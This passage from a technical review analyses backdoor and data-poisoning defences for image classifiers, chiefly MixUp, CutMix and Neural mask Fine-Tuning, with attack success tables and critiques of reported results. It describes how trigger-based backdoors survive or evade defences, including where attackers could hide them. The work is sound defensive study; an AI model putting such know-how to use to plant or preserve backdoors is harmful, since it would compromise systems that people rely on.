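| None | 100 / 98.3% | 85 / 85.0% | 57 / 45.6% | 94 / 94.3% |
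| MixUp | 100 / 99.8% | 85 / 85.3% | 42 / 23.9% | 95 / 94.4% |
| CutMix | 36 / 14.1% | 94 / 94.2% | 23 / 7.0% | 95 / 95.1% |

With the whole class patched and no augmentation, the network learned the patch instead of the class. Clean accuracy fell by about nine points, nearly the ten it would lose by misclassifying one class in ten. MixUp made no difference because its formula scales the patch and the label by the same weight. If a patched image has a weight of 0.7 in a blend, the patch appears at 70 per cent of its strength and the target class has 70 per cent of the label, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix can cut the patch away and keep much of the object, so the network has to learn what the target class looks like. This is why CutMix restored clean accuracy as well as weakening the backdoor.

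With only a tenth of the class patched, the network already learns the class's appearance from the other 4,500 images, and MixUp roughly halved the ASR in the larger experiment. MixUp also reduced the ASR of two subtler attacks in the 2021 paper, from 60 to 20 per cent for a hidden-trigger attack and from 65 to 25 per cent for a clean-label one. CutMix reduced them further, to 10 and 15 per cent.

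Borgnia and colleagues tried mixing images for a geometric reason. A flexible network can bend its decision boundary around a few poisoned images. This creates what they call a "gerrymandered" pocket, a small region in the space of possible images where the attacker's label applies, while everything around it belongs to another class. Suppose two ship images lie on opposite sides of a pocket labelled "aeroplane". MixUp requires every blend of the two to be labelled "ship", including blends that fall inside the pocket, so the pocket has to shrink or disappear.

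This explanation fits targeted poisoning better than a patch backdoor. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one particular test image misclassified and uses no trigger. Witches' Brew does this by slightly altering 1 per cent of the training images. The table shows how often it succeeded when the attacker had not anticipated the victim's defence, and when the attacker had prepared for it. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image, here with Cutout, and trains on the one with the highest loss. DP-SGD limits the influence of single images by clipping the training gradients and adding noise.

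| Defence | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| MixUp | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| MixUp of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD (stronger noise) | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

MixUp did better than CutMix against the unprepared attacker, the reverse of the result for patches. This would make sense if mixing mainly removes small pockets, since a patch backdoor is too broad to be one: it covers the patched version of every possible image. The figures are rough, though. They come from about 20 runs with one target image each, so the gap between 45 and 60 per cent is about three runs. The 2021 paper also gives a privacy-based guarantee for mixing combined with random noise.

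*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a later training-time defence, also uses MixUp, but in a supporting role. It deals with semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no labels. Blurring the images and changing the training objective cut ASR from 90 to 1 per cent, and the defence then adds MixUp to recover accuracy without strengthening the attack. The paper notes that the trigger survives the blending, but argues that spreading it over images of all classes weakens its link to the target.

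### Augmentation while repairing a backdoored network

Before NFT, the main test of MixUp as a repair method was in an appendix to *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), by the team that later designed RNP. Their method, NAD, fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network and then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which summarise where in the image each group of layers is most active. For comparison, they also fine-tuned backdoored networks with either MixUp or Cutout alone.

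The network was WRN-16-1, a narrow residual network with 16 layers. The defender had 5 per cent of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and trained for 10 epochs (passes through those images) in batches of 64. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every two epochs, so only about the first 80 updates used the full rate and the last two epochs used 0.00001. MixUp used α = 1, and the Cutout square was 3×3 pixels.

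The table shows the ASR remaining after each treatment. CL is a clean-label attack that combines a patch with adversarial noise. Refool overlays a reflection, like one in a window pane, and is the only attack in the table tested on traffic signs rather than CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Before repair | Standard fine-tuning | MixUp | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 68.22% | 28.17% |
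| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 96.20% | 50.22% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 99.11% | 15.30% |
| CL | 99.21% | 75.08% | 93.77% | 73.33% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 52.11% | 99.95% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 8.76% | 91.86% |
| Average ASR | 99.04% | 37.36% | 69.69% | 59.80% |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50% | 80.61% | 77.92% | 81.46% |

MixUp left most of the backdoors working and reduced clean accuracy more than the other treatments did. NAD reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 7.22 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that augmentation is not a general defence because it weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger.

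Some of the results support that conclusion. MixUp almost eliminated only one attack, Refool, whose reflections look much like MixUp blends. Cutout did fairly well against BadNets, whose 3×3 patch resembles a 3×3 hole. Other results fit the conclusion less well. Cutout's best result was against Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, while it left an ASR of 73.33 per cent against CL, which uses a 3×3 patch. The Refool figure for MixUp also needs checking, because it may involve a copying error. The paper gives exactly the same ASR, 8.76 per cent, for an unrelated defence against Refool, and the two clean accuracies, 77.84 and 78.84 per cent, differ in a single digit.

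The comparison with standard fine-tuning is also imperfect, because that baseline ran until it converged and already used augmentation in the form of random cropping, mirroring and a 9×9 Cutout square. Li and colleagues suggest that the black borders created by cropping may have acted like the black-and-white BadNets patch in the corner. Consistent with this, fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77 per cent when they moved the patch to the centre of the image. But it left only 12.65 per cent when they dimmed the central patch by a fifth, so position can't be the whole explanation.

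The schedule may also have put MixUp at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues found that MixUp helped most with larger networks and longer training runs, but this test used a small network and a short run. The drop in clean accuracy, which reached 9.4 points for the Trojan network, suggests that the network had not finished adapting to the blended images. The experiment is good evidence that adding MixUp to a brief fine-tuning run doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but weaker evidence about MixUp under other conditions.

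In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched 71 image transformations for combinations that worked against known attacks. They then used six of them for fine-tuning and three to distort every input at test time. Fine-tuning alone (five epochs on 10,000 clean images) eliminated one Trojan backdoor in a face-recognition network but left another, with a square trigger, at up to 100 per cent ASR. Distorting the inputs as well reduced its ASR to 1.5 per cent.

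### Why success in training need not carry over to repair

During training on poisoned data, augmentation acts on the trigger. CutMix works because it cuts the trigger patch off target-class images, so the network trains on the class without the patch before it depends on the patch alone. During repair, the clean validation set contains no patch to cut and nothing that contradicts the rule that a patch means "aeroplane", so the network can fit every augmented image and still keep the rule.

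The geometric argument is also much weaker. MixUp on clean images directly constrains the network's outputs only on the straight lines between those images. An image with a sharp checkerboard in one corner will rarely lie on such a line, because averaging two ordinary photographs seldom produces a checkerboard. MixUp can therefore change the network's outputs on triggered images only indirectly, through weights that clean and triggered images share. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on blends of clean images, so fine-tuning hardly changes them. If an altered image happens to resemble the trigger, it may activate those neurons and allow fine-tuning to correct them, which would explain the pattern that Li and colleagues thought they saw.

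MixUp's failure to stop a backdoor during training is also weak evidence about whether it can remove one afterwards. It failed against the fully patched class because it blended the patch and the target label in the same proportion, and a defender with only clean images never creates such blends. Whether clean blends can disable a backdoor depends on how strongly they disturb the shared weights, which depends in turn on the network, the learning rate, the length of training and which parameters may change. NFT differs from the 2021 experiment in all of these, and Karim and colleagues report the opposite result, with MixUp and learned masks reducing ASR to below 2 per cent against BadNets, Trojan and Blend.

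## How Neural mask Fine-Tuning works

NFT trains only the masks of a backdoored network on blends of clean images, whereas the 2021 test of MixUp fine-tuned the weights themselves.

### The training procedure

In a convolutional network, each filter counts as one neuron and receives a single mask, however many weights it has. Karim and colleagues write θ⊙M for the masked network, in which each mask multiplies all the weights coming into its neuron. For CIFAR-10, purification runs as follows:

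1. Give every neuron a mask of 1. The network behaves exactly as before.
2. Take a batch of 128 images from the clean validation set and blend them in pairs with MixUp, along with their labels.
3. Pass the blends through the masked network and compute the loss. Add a penalty for masks that have moved away from 1.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the masks, and move each mask a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. The weights, the biases and the masks of the first layer stay fixed.
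5. Clip the masks. Any mask above 1 returns to 1, and any mask below its layer's floor μ(l) returns to the floor.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 100 epochs, then multiply the final masks into the weights.

The purified network has the same size and speed as the original, because each masked weight is again a single number. With 500 clean images an epoch contains four batches, so the whole repair takes about 400 updates. The learning rate is 0.05 and the momentum 0.95, which means that each step carries over 95 per cent of the previous one. (The supplement lists a momentum of 0.9.)

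The loss in step 3 is the MixUp loss

L_mix(θ⊙M) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E_λ[ ℓ( ỹᵢⱼ, f(x̃ᵢⱼ; θ⊙M) ) ]

where x̃ᵢⱼ is the blend of images i and j, ỹᵢⱼ is the matching blend of their labels, and E_λ is the average over the random mixing weight λ. The double sum covers every pair from the N clean images. For 500 images that makes 250,000 ordered pairs, of which each batch samples a few. Even ten images form 45 different pairs, and MixUp can blend each pair in any proportion.

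The complete objective adds the penalty and the limits on the masks:

M̂ = arg min over M of [ L_mix(θ⊙M) + η_c ‖M₀ − M‖₁ ],
with μ(l) ≤ m ≤ 1 for every mask m in layer l

M₀ contains the masks' starting values, all equal to 1, so ‖M₀ − M‖₁ is the total distance the masks have moved. The coefficient η_c sets the strength of the penalty. Neural mask Fine-Tuning does not use the adversarial search of ANP and AWM, so each update needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

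The upper limit of 1 means NFT can weaken neurons but never strengthen them. Karim and colleagues describe the aim as suppressing the neurons that the backdoor affects and bolstering those that support clean accuracy, but a neuron can gain influence only relative to other neurons, when NFT weakens those more.

### A worked example with one neuron

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. The first, u₁, is high when an image contains smooth areas such as sky, and the second, u₂, is high when a checkerboard appears in the corner. The neuron's weights are 1 and 5 and its bias is −0.5. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. With mask m, the neuron's output is

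max( 0, m(1·u₁ + 5·u₂) − 0.5 )

A picture of a frog against a smooth background gives u = (2, 0), and adding the trigger changes this to u = (2, 1).

| | Clean frog | Frog with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of inputs | 2 | 7 |
| Output at mask 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Output at mask 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Suppose the neuron's output counts as points for "aeroplane", and the rest of the network contributes 4 points for "frog". At mask 1, the network classifies the clean picture as a frog by 4 points to 1.5, but the trigger raises the neuron's output to 6.5, so the network classifies the triggered picture as an aeroplane. Lowering the mask to 0.3 keeps the neuron but reduces its output for the triggered picture to 1.6, about what it was for the clean picture at mask 1. The network then classifies the triggered picture as a frog again.

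The repair also removes most of the support this neuron gave to real aeroplanes photographed against the sky, because its response to smooth areas falls from 1.5 to 0.1. The drop is much larger than 70 per cent because the mask scales the weights but not the negative bias. With a bias of +0.5, the response would have fallen only from 2.5 to 1.1.

Karim and colleagues leave the biases unchanged because changing them may harm accuracy, and Wu and Wang did the same in ANP for the same reason. When Karim and colleagues trained the biases as well, the average loss of clean accuracy grew by half a percentage point and ASR hardly changed.

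### Why train masks instead of weights

Karim and colleagues say they train masks instead of weights mainly to avoid overfitting, since fine-tuning millions of weights on 500 images can fit those images in ways that fail on others. By Wu and Wang's count of neurons, a ResNet-18 needs only about one mask for every 2,300 weights. In their conference slides, Karim and colleagues give a 25-fold reduction. That figure matches the 5×5 grid of weights in their diagram, but a filter in an actual network also extends across all the channels of the layer below. In the last layers of a ResNet-18, a 3×3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 weights.

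Neural mask Fine-Tuning is also meant to keep the purified network close to the original. A mask changes how strongly a neuron responds but not which pattern it responds to, because the neuron's weights keep their proportions. For example, a mask can weaken a neuron that detects frogs but can't make it detect something else.

Karim and colleagues mention speed as a third advantage. But training masks doesn't save much time by itself, because mask gradients require the same backward pass through the network as weight gradients. Most of the speedup over ANP and AWM probably comes from omitting the adversarial search.

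The example suggests another advantage of masks, which Karim and colleagues don't discuss. Blends of clean images contain no checkerboard, so u₂ is 0 for all of them. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so the trigger weight of 5 never changes. A mask scales both of the neuron's weights by the same factor. If the MixUp loss falls when the neuron responds less to smooth areas, gradient descent lowers the mask, which also shrinks the trigger weight. At a mask of 0.3, its effective value is 1.5, even though no training image activated it.

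This works only if the neuron responds to some clean blends. If the bias in the example were −3, the clean picture would give 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, while the triggered picture would still give 7 − 3 = 4. When a neuron outputs 0 for every blend, the gradient for its mask is also 0, so the MixUp loss can't lower the mask. Fine-Pruning deletes such idle neurons. NFT can weaken a backdoor that relies on them only indirectly, through active neurons that feed them or later neurons that pass on their signal.

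A low MixUp loss also doesn't prove that the masks have weakened the backdoor. An ordinarily trained network is overconfident on blended images, and it can become less confident just by shrinking its final scores. In the previous section's example, the network had a loss of 2.08 on a blend of 70 per cent frog and 30 per cent truck. If all ten masks in the last layer fell to 0.3, and the network had spread its remaining probability evenly over the other eight classes, the loss would drop to about 1.40. But multiplying every class score by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, so, biases aside, the predicted class of every image would stay the same, with or without a trigger. Karim and colleagues report large falls in ASR, which show that their training did more than shrink the scores, but the objective doesn't rule out that solution. The penalty on mask changes even favours it slightly,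 because only ten masks have to change.

### The penalty that pulls masks towards 1

Karim and colleagues motivate the penalty, or mask regulariser, with an experiment that used one clean image per class. They planted a Trojan backdoor in a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and used t-SNE to plot its internal representation of each image as a point on a plane. The triggered images formed an eleventh cluster beside the target class. NFT without the penalty broke up that cluster but also narrowed the gaps between the ten ordinary clusters, which they attribute to overfitting. With the penalty, the gaps were wider. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the plots illustrate the idea but are only weak evidence for it.

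Because no mask exceeds 1, the distance of each mask from its starting value is 1 − m. For n masks, the penalty is therefore

η_c ‖M₀ − M‖₁ = η_c Σ (1 − m) = η_c n − η_c Σ m

Apart from the constant η_c n, which doesn't affect training, this has the same form as AWM's penalty, γ Σ m, but the opposite sign. It therefore pushes every mask towards 1 instead of 0, with a gradient of constant size η_c.

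The difference matters most for neurons that have no effect on the clean images. In NFT, a mask drops below 1 only if lowering it reduces the MixUp loss by more than η_c per unit of mask. All other masks stay at exactly 1, so the changes are sparse. A backdoor neuron with no effect on these images would therefore keep its full strength under NFT's penalty, whereas AWM's penalty would weaken it. Karim and colleagues accept this because they designed the penalty to protect clean accuracy and rely on the MixUp loss to remove the backdoor.

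They set η_c to 5 × 10⁻⁴ divided by the number of clean images per class, so the penalty weakens as the data grow.

| Setting | Clean images | Images per class (average) | η_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one image per class | 10 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 500 | 50 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GTSRB | about 1,180 | 27 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5,000 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ImageNet | about 38,400 | 38 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

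In the standard setting of 50 images per class, the penalty does little to keep masks at 1. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a momentum of 0.95, a constant gradient moves a mask by roughly the size of that gradient at each update. The penalty's gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁵ can therefore shift a mask by only about 0.004 over 400 updates. With one image per class, each epoch is a single batch, and the penalty can shift a mask by about 0.05 over 100 updates. The penalty's weaker effect with more data fits the view of Karim and colleagues that overfitting is a smaller problem once the defender has 1 per cent of the training data. Their slides describe most filters as intact, but their paper describes the learned masks as more evenly distributed than AWM's.

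Weight decay, a routine setting that pulls trained numbers towards 0, may work against the penalty. The supplement lists a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but Karim and colleagues don't specify whether they applied it to the masks. If they did, it would pull a mask near 1 downwards as strongly as the one-image penalty pulls it upwards, and fifty times as strongly as the penalty for 50 images. A mask with no gradient from the MixUp loss would then drift down to about 0.82 over 400 updates. Weight decay would therefore weaken idle backdoor neurons somewhat, even though nothing in the published objective does.

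### A lower limit for each layer

The mask floor is the lowest value that a mask may take, and it depends on how deep the neuron's layer lies in the network:

μ(l) = α · exp(−βl)

Here l is the layer's number, counting from the input, and the defender chooses the constants α and β, which are separate from the parameters of MixUp's Beta distribution. Karim and colleagues got their best results with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

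| Layer l | Floor μ(l) | Largest possible reduction of a neuron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The floor protects early layers because all classes depend on them. Karim and colleagues describe the first layer's features as mostly invariant and useful for generalisation, and consider deeper layers more responsible for the network's decisions. They therefore don't train the first layer's masks, which stay at exactly 1, so the floor of 0.49 has no effect there. The second layer has much less protection, since its masks can fall to 0.29. From the fifth layer on, the floor allows almost any value.

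The schedule also assumes that backdoors depend mainly on later layers. Karim and colleagues support this with the masks that NFT learned against LIRA on CIFAR-10, where purification succeeded although the first couple of layers changed very little. This evidence covers only one attack, and other attackers might deliberately put the backdoor in early layers. To test this, they trained a clean PreActResNet-18, froze its last five convolutional layers and retrained the others on poisoned data. ASR exceeded 90 per cent only when they poisoned 75 per cent of the data, which reduced clean accuracy to below 27 per cent.

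The experiment suggests that a backdoor is hard to plant without changing the last layers. It doesn't show whether NFT could remove a backdoor from the second or third layer, where the floor restricts NFT most. Freezing five of the network's 17 convolutional layers left 12 free to change, including many in which NFT can reduce a neuron almost to zero.

Karim and colleagues add that the floor shortens the running time by reducing the range of masks to search. But the range shrinks noticeably only in the first few layers, and a gradient descent step takes just as long to compute in a narrow range as in a wide one. NFT also runs for a fixed number of epochs, so the floor would save time only if NFT needed fewer of them.

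Since μ(l) is always above 0, NFT never removes a neuron completely. Karim and colleagues present this as protection against accidental pruning, but it gives little protection in deep layers, because a neuron whose weights are scaled to 0.5 per cent of their original values contributes almost nothing. Even a mask of 0.07 would silence the neuron in the example above, because the triggered picture would give 0.07 × 7 − 0.5, just below 0. The slides describe a few filters as pruned, with a mask value of 0, but these masks are presumably at floors too small to distinguish from 0 in a diagram. NFT can therefore effectively delete neurons, but only deep in the network and only if doing so lowers the loss.

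### Batch normalisation can undo a mask

Most convolutional image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a step that puts each filter's output on a standard scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, defined it as

y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

where x is the filter's output, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are now a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. Once training is over, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training data.

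If a mask multiplies the filter's weights by 0.3 during training, it also multiplies x, the batch mean and the batch's standard deviation by 0.3. The factor cancels, so y stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this an advantage because it makes training less sensitive to the size of the weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) describes such filters as scale-invariant, unlike γ and β. Apart from the effect of ε, every mask value above 0 produces the same network, so the MixUp loss has no gradient with respect to the mask and can't train it.

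In the earlier example, the neuron's weighted sum was 2 for the clean picture and 7 for the triggered one. The table gives y, before ReLU, assuming that the neuron's weighted sums on clean images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that γ = 1 and β = 0.

| Where a mask of 0.3 acts | Clean frog | Frog with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0 | 5 |
| Filter weights, with the old mean and variance kept | −1.4 | 0.1 |
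| Filter weights, with mean and variance measured again | 0 | 5 |
| Batch normalisation's scale γ | 0 | 1.5 |

With the old statistics, the mask nearly eliminates the response to the trigger. Measuring the statistics again after masking gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. These new values restore the full response of 5, so the backdoor in this neuron would return even though its mask is still 0.3.

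Wu and Wang noticed the problem when they designed ANP. In networks with batch normalisation, they apply the masks and the adversarial changes to the normalisation parameters instead of the filter's weights. Chai and Chen describe the same adjustment. In the version of ANP that *TARE* (2026) uses, the mask multiplies only the scale γ, so a neuron with a mask of 0 still passes its shift β to the next layer. That value is the same for every image, so it carries no information about the trigger.

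Karim and colleagues don't discuss batch normalisation in the paper or its supplement. Their formulas apply the masks to the weights, but the researchers don't specify whether the mean and variance stay fixed while the masks train. If they stay fixed, the masks work but also shift the neuron's output, as the −1.4 in the table shows. If they are computed from each batch, many of the masks have no effect. The stored averages would also move towards those of blended images, changing the network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the masks.

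The cancellation wouldn't affect every layer. PreActResNet-18 consists mainly of eight blocks with two convolutional layers each. Batch normalisation directly follows the first layer of a block, so masks on that layer's filters would cancel. The network adds the second layer's output to a copy of the block's input before normalising the sum, so a mask on the second layer changes the balance between the two and keeps some effect. No batch normalisation follows the final classification layer, so masks work normally there. The low ASRs that Karim and colleagues report are therefore compatible with either treatment of the statistics.

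Anyone reimplementing NFT from the paper has to decide how to handle the batch normalisation statistics. The safest choices are to freeze them or to mask γ, as ANP does. Freezing them only during purification isn't enough if the owner later fine-tunes the network on new data, because standard training code recomputes the mean and variance. That would cancel the mask on any filter that feeds directly into batch normalisation.

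## What NFT's experiments show

Karim and colleagues tested NFT mainly on image classifiers that they had backdoored themselves. Their central experiment covers 14 attacks on CIFAR-10. In most of them, they poisoned 10 per cent of the training images, and the defender had 500 clean images. Besides the eight attacks described earlier, they included Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image; CLB, a clean-label patch attack; FBA, which uses an image's style as the trigger; and BPPA, which reduces the number of colours. The other two are all-to-all versions of Trojan and Dynamic.

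The experiments compared NFT with ANP, I-BAU, AWM, RNP and FT-SAM. Zhu (2023) designed FT-SAM to shrink the weights of backdoor neurons, which are often larger than those of other neurons, in *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization*. FT-SAM fine-tunes the whole network, but before each update it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It also roughly doubles the computation needed for each update.

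### Results across attacks and datasets

The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet. The times are for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card.

| Method | ASR drop, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost | Time | ASR drop, ImageNet | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 92.63 | 5.94 | 118.1 s | 90.08 | 5.17 |
| I-BAU | 88.10 | 4.66 | 92.5 s | 88.90 | 7.41 |
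| AWM | 91.21 | 3.71 | 112.5 s | 90.01 | 4.72 |
| FT-SAM | 92.61 | 4.26 | 98.7 s | 92.24 | 5.61 |
| RNP | 92.06 | 2.95 | 102.6 s | 89.37 | 3.66 |
| NFT | 95.56 | 1.81 | 28.4 s | 94.03 | 2.84 |

NFT had the best average on every measure. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3 per cent for ten of the 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, and to below 5 per cent for all 11 attacks on ImageNet. The averages were similar on traffic signs, where ASR fell by 97.39 points and accuracy by 1.79, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR fell by 96.64 points and accuracy by 3.15.

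Two attacks account for more than half of NFT's lead over FT-SAM on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM left an ASR of 38.81 per cent on the composite attack and 22.31 per cent on FBA. On the other twelve attacks it averaged 3.9 per cent, against 1.9 per cent for NFT. (The individual results also give FT-SAM an average drop of 91.6 points, one less than the printed figure.)

The running times depend partly on how long each method trained. Karim and colleagues ran ANP for 500 epochs and NFT for 100. They don't give a time for plain fine-tuning, but each update needs the same two passes through the network as an NFT update, so their 125 epochs on 500 images probably took about 35 seconds. NFT is fast compared with methods that search for something, but not with plain fine-tuning.

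None of these tables reports how much the results vary between runs. One experiment, on the Dynamic attack with ten clean images, appears in two tables with different results. After NFT, the ASR was 4.83 per cent and the accuracy 80.51 per cent in one table, compared with 6.91 and 83.10 per cent in the other. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore mean little, at least when clean data are this scarce.

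The ImageNet settings are also unclear. The results table gives a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, but the supplement gives 5 per cent. The supplement lists both 2 and 10 epochs of fine-tuning.

### Where NFT does less well

The composite attack was the hardest to remove. NFT reduced its attack success rate from 93.20 to 21.60 per cent, while RNP reduced it to 17.72 and the other methods to between 28 and 45. Classifying clean images also requires the neurons that detect this attack's trigger, so NFT probably can't scale them down far without raising the MixUp loss.

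NFT's label correction rate on SIG was only 55.18 per cent, but every other method's was also low. I-BAU reached 39.46 per cent, and FT-SAM, the best, reached 57.64 per cent. This supports the idea that SIG's stripes themselves make the images harder to recognise. On the other five attacks in that comparison, NFT correctly labelled between 81 and 87 per cent of triggered images, 4 to 8 points below its accuracy on clean ones.

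NFT also left more of the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned more of the data.

| Attack | ASR at 10% poisoning | 25% | 35% | 50% | Accuracy lost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.74% | 2.49% | 4.58% | 17.20% | 6.4 points |
| Trojan | 1.64% | 2.46% | 4.73% | 6.10% | 2.0 points |
| WaNet | 2.38% | 3.49% | 5.74% | 9.20% | 5.7 points |
| LIRA | 1.53% | 2.54% | 6.81% | 8.75% | 2.0 points |

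Few attackers could poison half of a dataset, so the last column of ASRs is an extreme case. Karim and colleagues report that RNP and FT-SAM did worse than NFT at these rates, but some of the figures look like copying errors. At 25 per cent poisoning, FT-SAM has the same ASR (7.81 per cent) and accuracy (82.22 per cent) for BadNets and WaNet, and the same ASR (11.96 per cent) and accuracy (79.28 per cent) for Trojan and LIRA.

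With only one clean image per class, NFT weakened backdoors on the larger datasets but also made the networks less accurate. In tests with the Trojan and ISSBA attacks on traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the attack success rate fell to between 6.5 and 17.4 per cent, and accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points.

Their test against an informed attacker, described in the previous section, didn't measure whether NFT would remove the resulting backdoor.

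### Plain fine-tuning already removes most of these backdoors

The main comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning, the simplest defence. Karim and colleagues tested it in the supplement by fine-tuning all the weights on the same number of clean images, without masks or MixUp. Across nine attacks, this left an ASR of between 3.04 and 8.73 per cent, with an average of 6.0 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for NFT. The five rivals in the main comparison averaged between 6.2 and 11.4 per cent on the same attacks, so none of them had a lower average ASR than plain fine-tuning.

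Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points over seven of the attacks, compared with 1.9 points for NFT. The accuracy figures for the other two attacks are hard to believe. For FBA, fine-tuning on 500 images supposedly raised accuracy from 90.78 to 95.32 per cent, slightly above that of the network that had never been poisoned. Leaving those two figures aside, the attack success rate in these tests was about 3 points lower after NFT than after plain fine-tuning, and accuracy was about 3 points higher.

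Other researchers have found plain fine-tuning much less effective. It left an average ASR of 37.4 per cent in the 2021 test of MixUp by Li, Lyu and colleagues, and 34.8 per cent in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. *TARE*, a 2026 study of how much defences reduce accuracy, reports results that differ sharply between attacks. Plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD each brought BadNets to 5 per cent ASR or less in all 11 runs. Against Blend and three other attacks, the same three methods reached that level in only 1 of 69 runs. In the NFT experiments, plain fine-tuning left Blend at 4.81 per cent.

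Details of training can change the results considerably. With the same fine-tuning settings against BadNets, *TARE* reports an average ASR of 1.5 per cent using BackdoorBench's code and 37 per cent using its own. The learning rate the attacker used to plant the backdoor also mattered. The three methods succeeded in 15 of 33 cases when that rate stayed constant, and in all 33 when it fell gradually.

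Ordinary training on clean images produced nearly as large a drop as NFT's 95.56 points, so most of that drop isn't evidence for masks or MixUp in particular. The backdoors in these experiments were therefore either unusually fragile or unusually well matched to the fine-tuning settings.

### What MixUp, the penalty and the floor contribute

Karim and colleagues tested NFT with one part removed at a time, using 10 or 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table averages their results over the Dynamic, WaNet and LIRA attacks. Before repair, the networks had an average ASR of 99.3 per cent and an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent.

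| Version | ASR, 10 images | Accuracy | ASR, 100 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NFT | 4.8% | 82.3% | 2.2% | 89.5% |
| Without MixUp | 11.5% | 82.0% | 9.2% | 89.3% |
| Without the penalty | 4.9% | 76.0% | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the floor | 5.8% | 81.6% | 4.0% | 88.5% |
| FT-SAM | 9.8% | 74.0% | 5.4% | 86.7% |
| AWM | 87.1% | 61.5% | 9.1% | 85.2% |

MixUp lowered ASR by about 7 points in these averages (Karim and colleagues put the effect at around 6) and hardly affected accuracy. With 100 images, masks trained on unblended images cut ASR from about 99 to 9.2 per cent. Adding MixUp cut it to 2.2 per cent, removing about three quarters of what remained.

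That result is surprising because the backdoor survived when Wu and Wang trained masks on the ordinary loss for clean images, and it survived the same kind of training in the later RNP paper. The difference may come from how Karim and colleagues handled weight decay or batch normalisation, which they don't specify. They describe this version as lacking "strong augmentations", so it may also have used milder ones, such as cropping and mirroring.

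Without the penalty on mask changes, accuracy fell by more than 6 points with either amount of data, while ASR stayed about the same. The size of this effect is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With 100 images, the formula sets η_c to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is enough to move a mask by only about 0.005 over the whole repair.

Another experiment, which varied η_c and averaged the results over the attacks, suggests that the penalty was stronger in practice than the formula implies. The results at η_c = 5 × 10⁻⁴ match those of the main experiment, for which the formula would give 1 × 10⁻⁵. If Karim and colleagues used the larger value, the penalty could move a mask by about 0.2 over 400 updates, which is enough to matter. They may instead have listed the constant before dividing it by the number of images per class. Raising the listed value from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻² reduced the accuracy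 loss from 2.12 to 1.46 points, but also reduced the average drop in ASR from 95.7 to 94.3 points.

Removing the floor had the smallest effect, raising ASR by 1 to 2 points. The increase is odd, because the floor only stops masks from falling and so should protect backdoor neurons if it affects them at all. The difference may be noise. ASR is also not very sensitive to the constants α and β, ranging from 1.53 to 5.23 per cent across nine combinations tested on LIRA. The published values are the best of the nine, but a real defender couldn't choose them this way without knowing the trigger.

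The learning rate seems to matter even less, but the evidence comes only from SIG. Reducing the rate fifty-fold, from 0.05 to 0.001, changed ASR from 0.12 to 0.16 per cent. Such a small change suggests that this backdoor is easy to remove, so the test provides little evidence about harder ones.

### Replacing MixUp with other augmentations

A separate experiment kept the masks and changed the augmentation. RandAug applies several random changes to an image, such as rotations and colour shifts, and AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. In the adversarial version, the defender trains on images with small changes computed to mislead the network. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then clean accuracy.

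| Augmentation | BadNets | SIG | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 1.74 / 90.82% | 0.12 / 87.16% | 0.31 / 93.17% |
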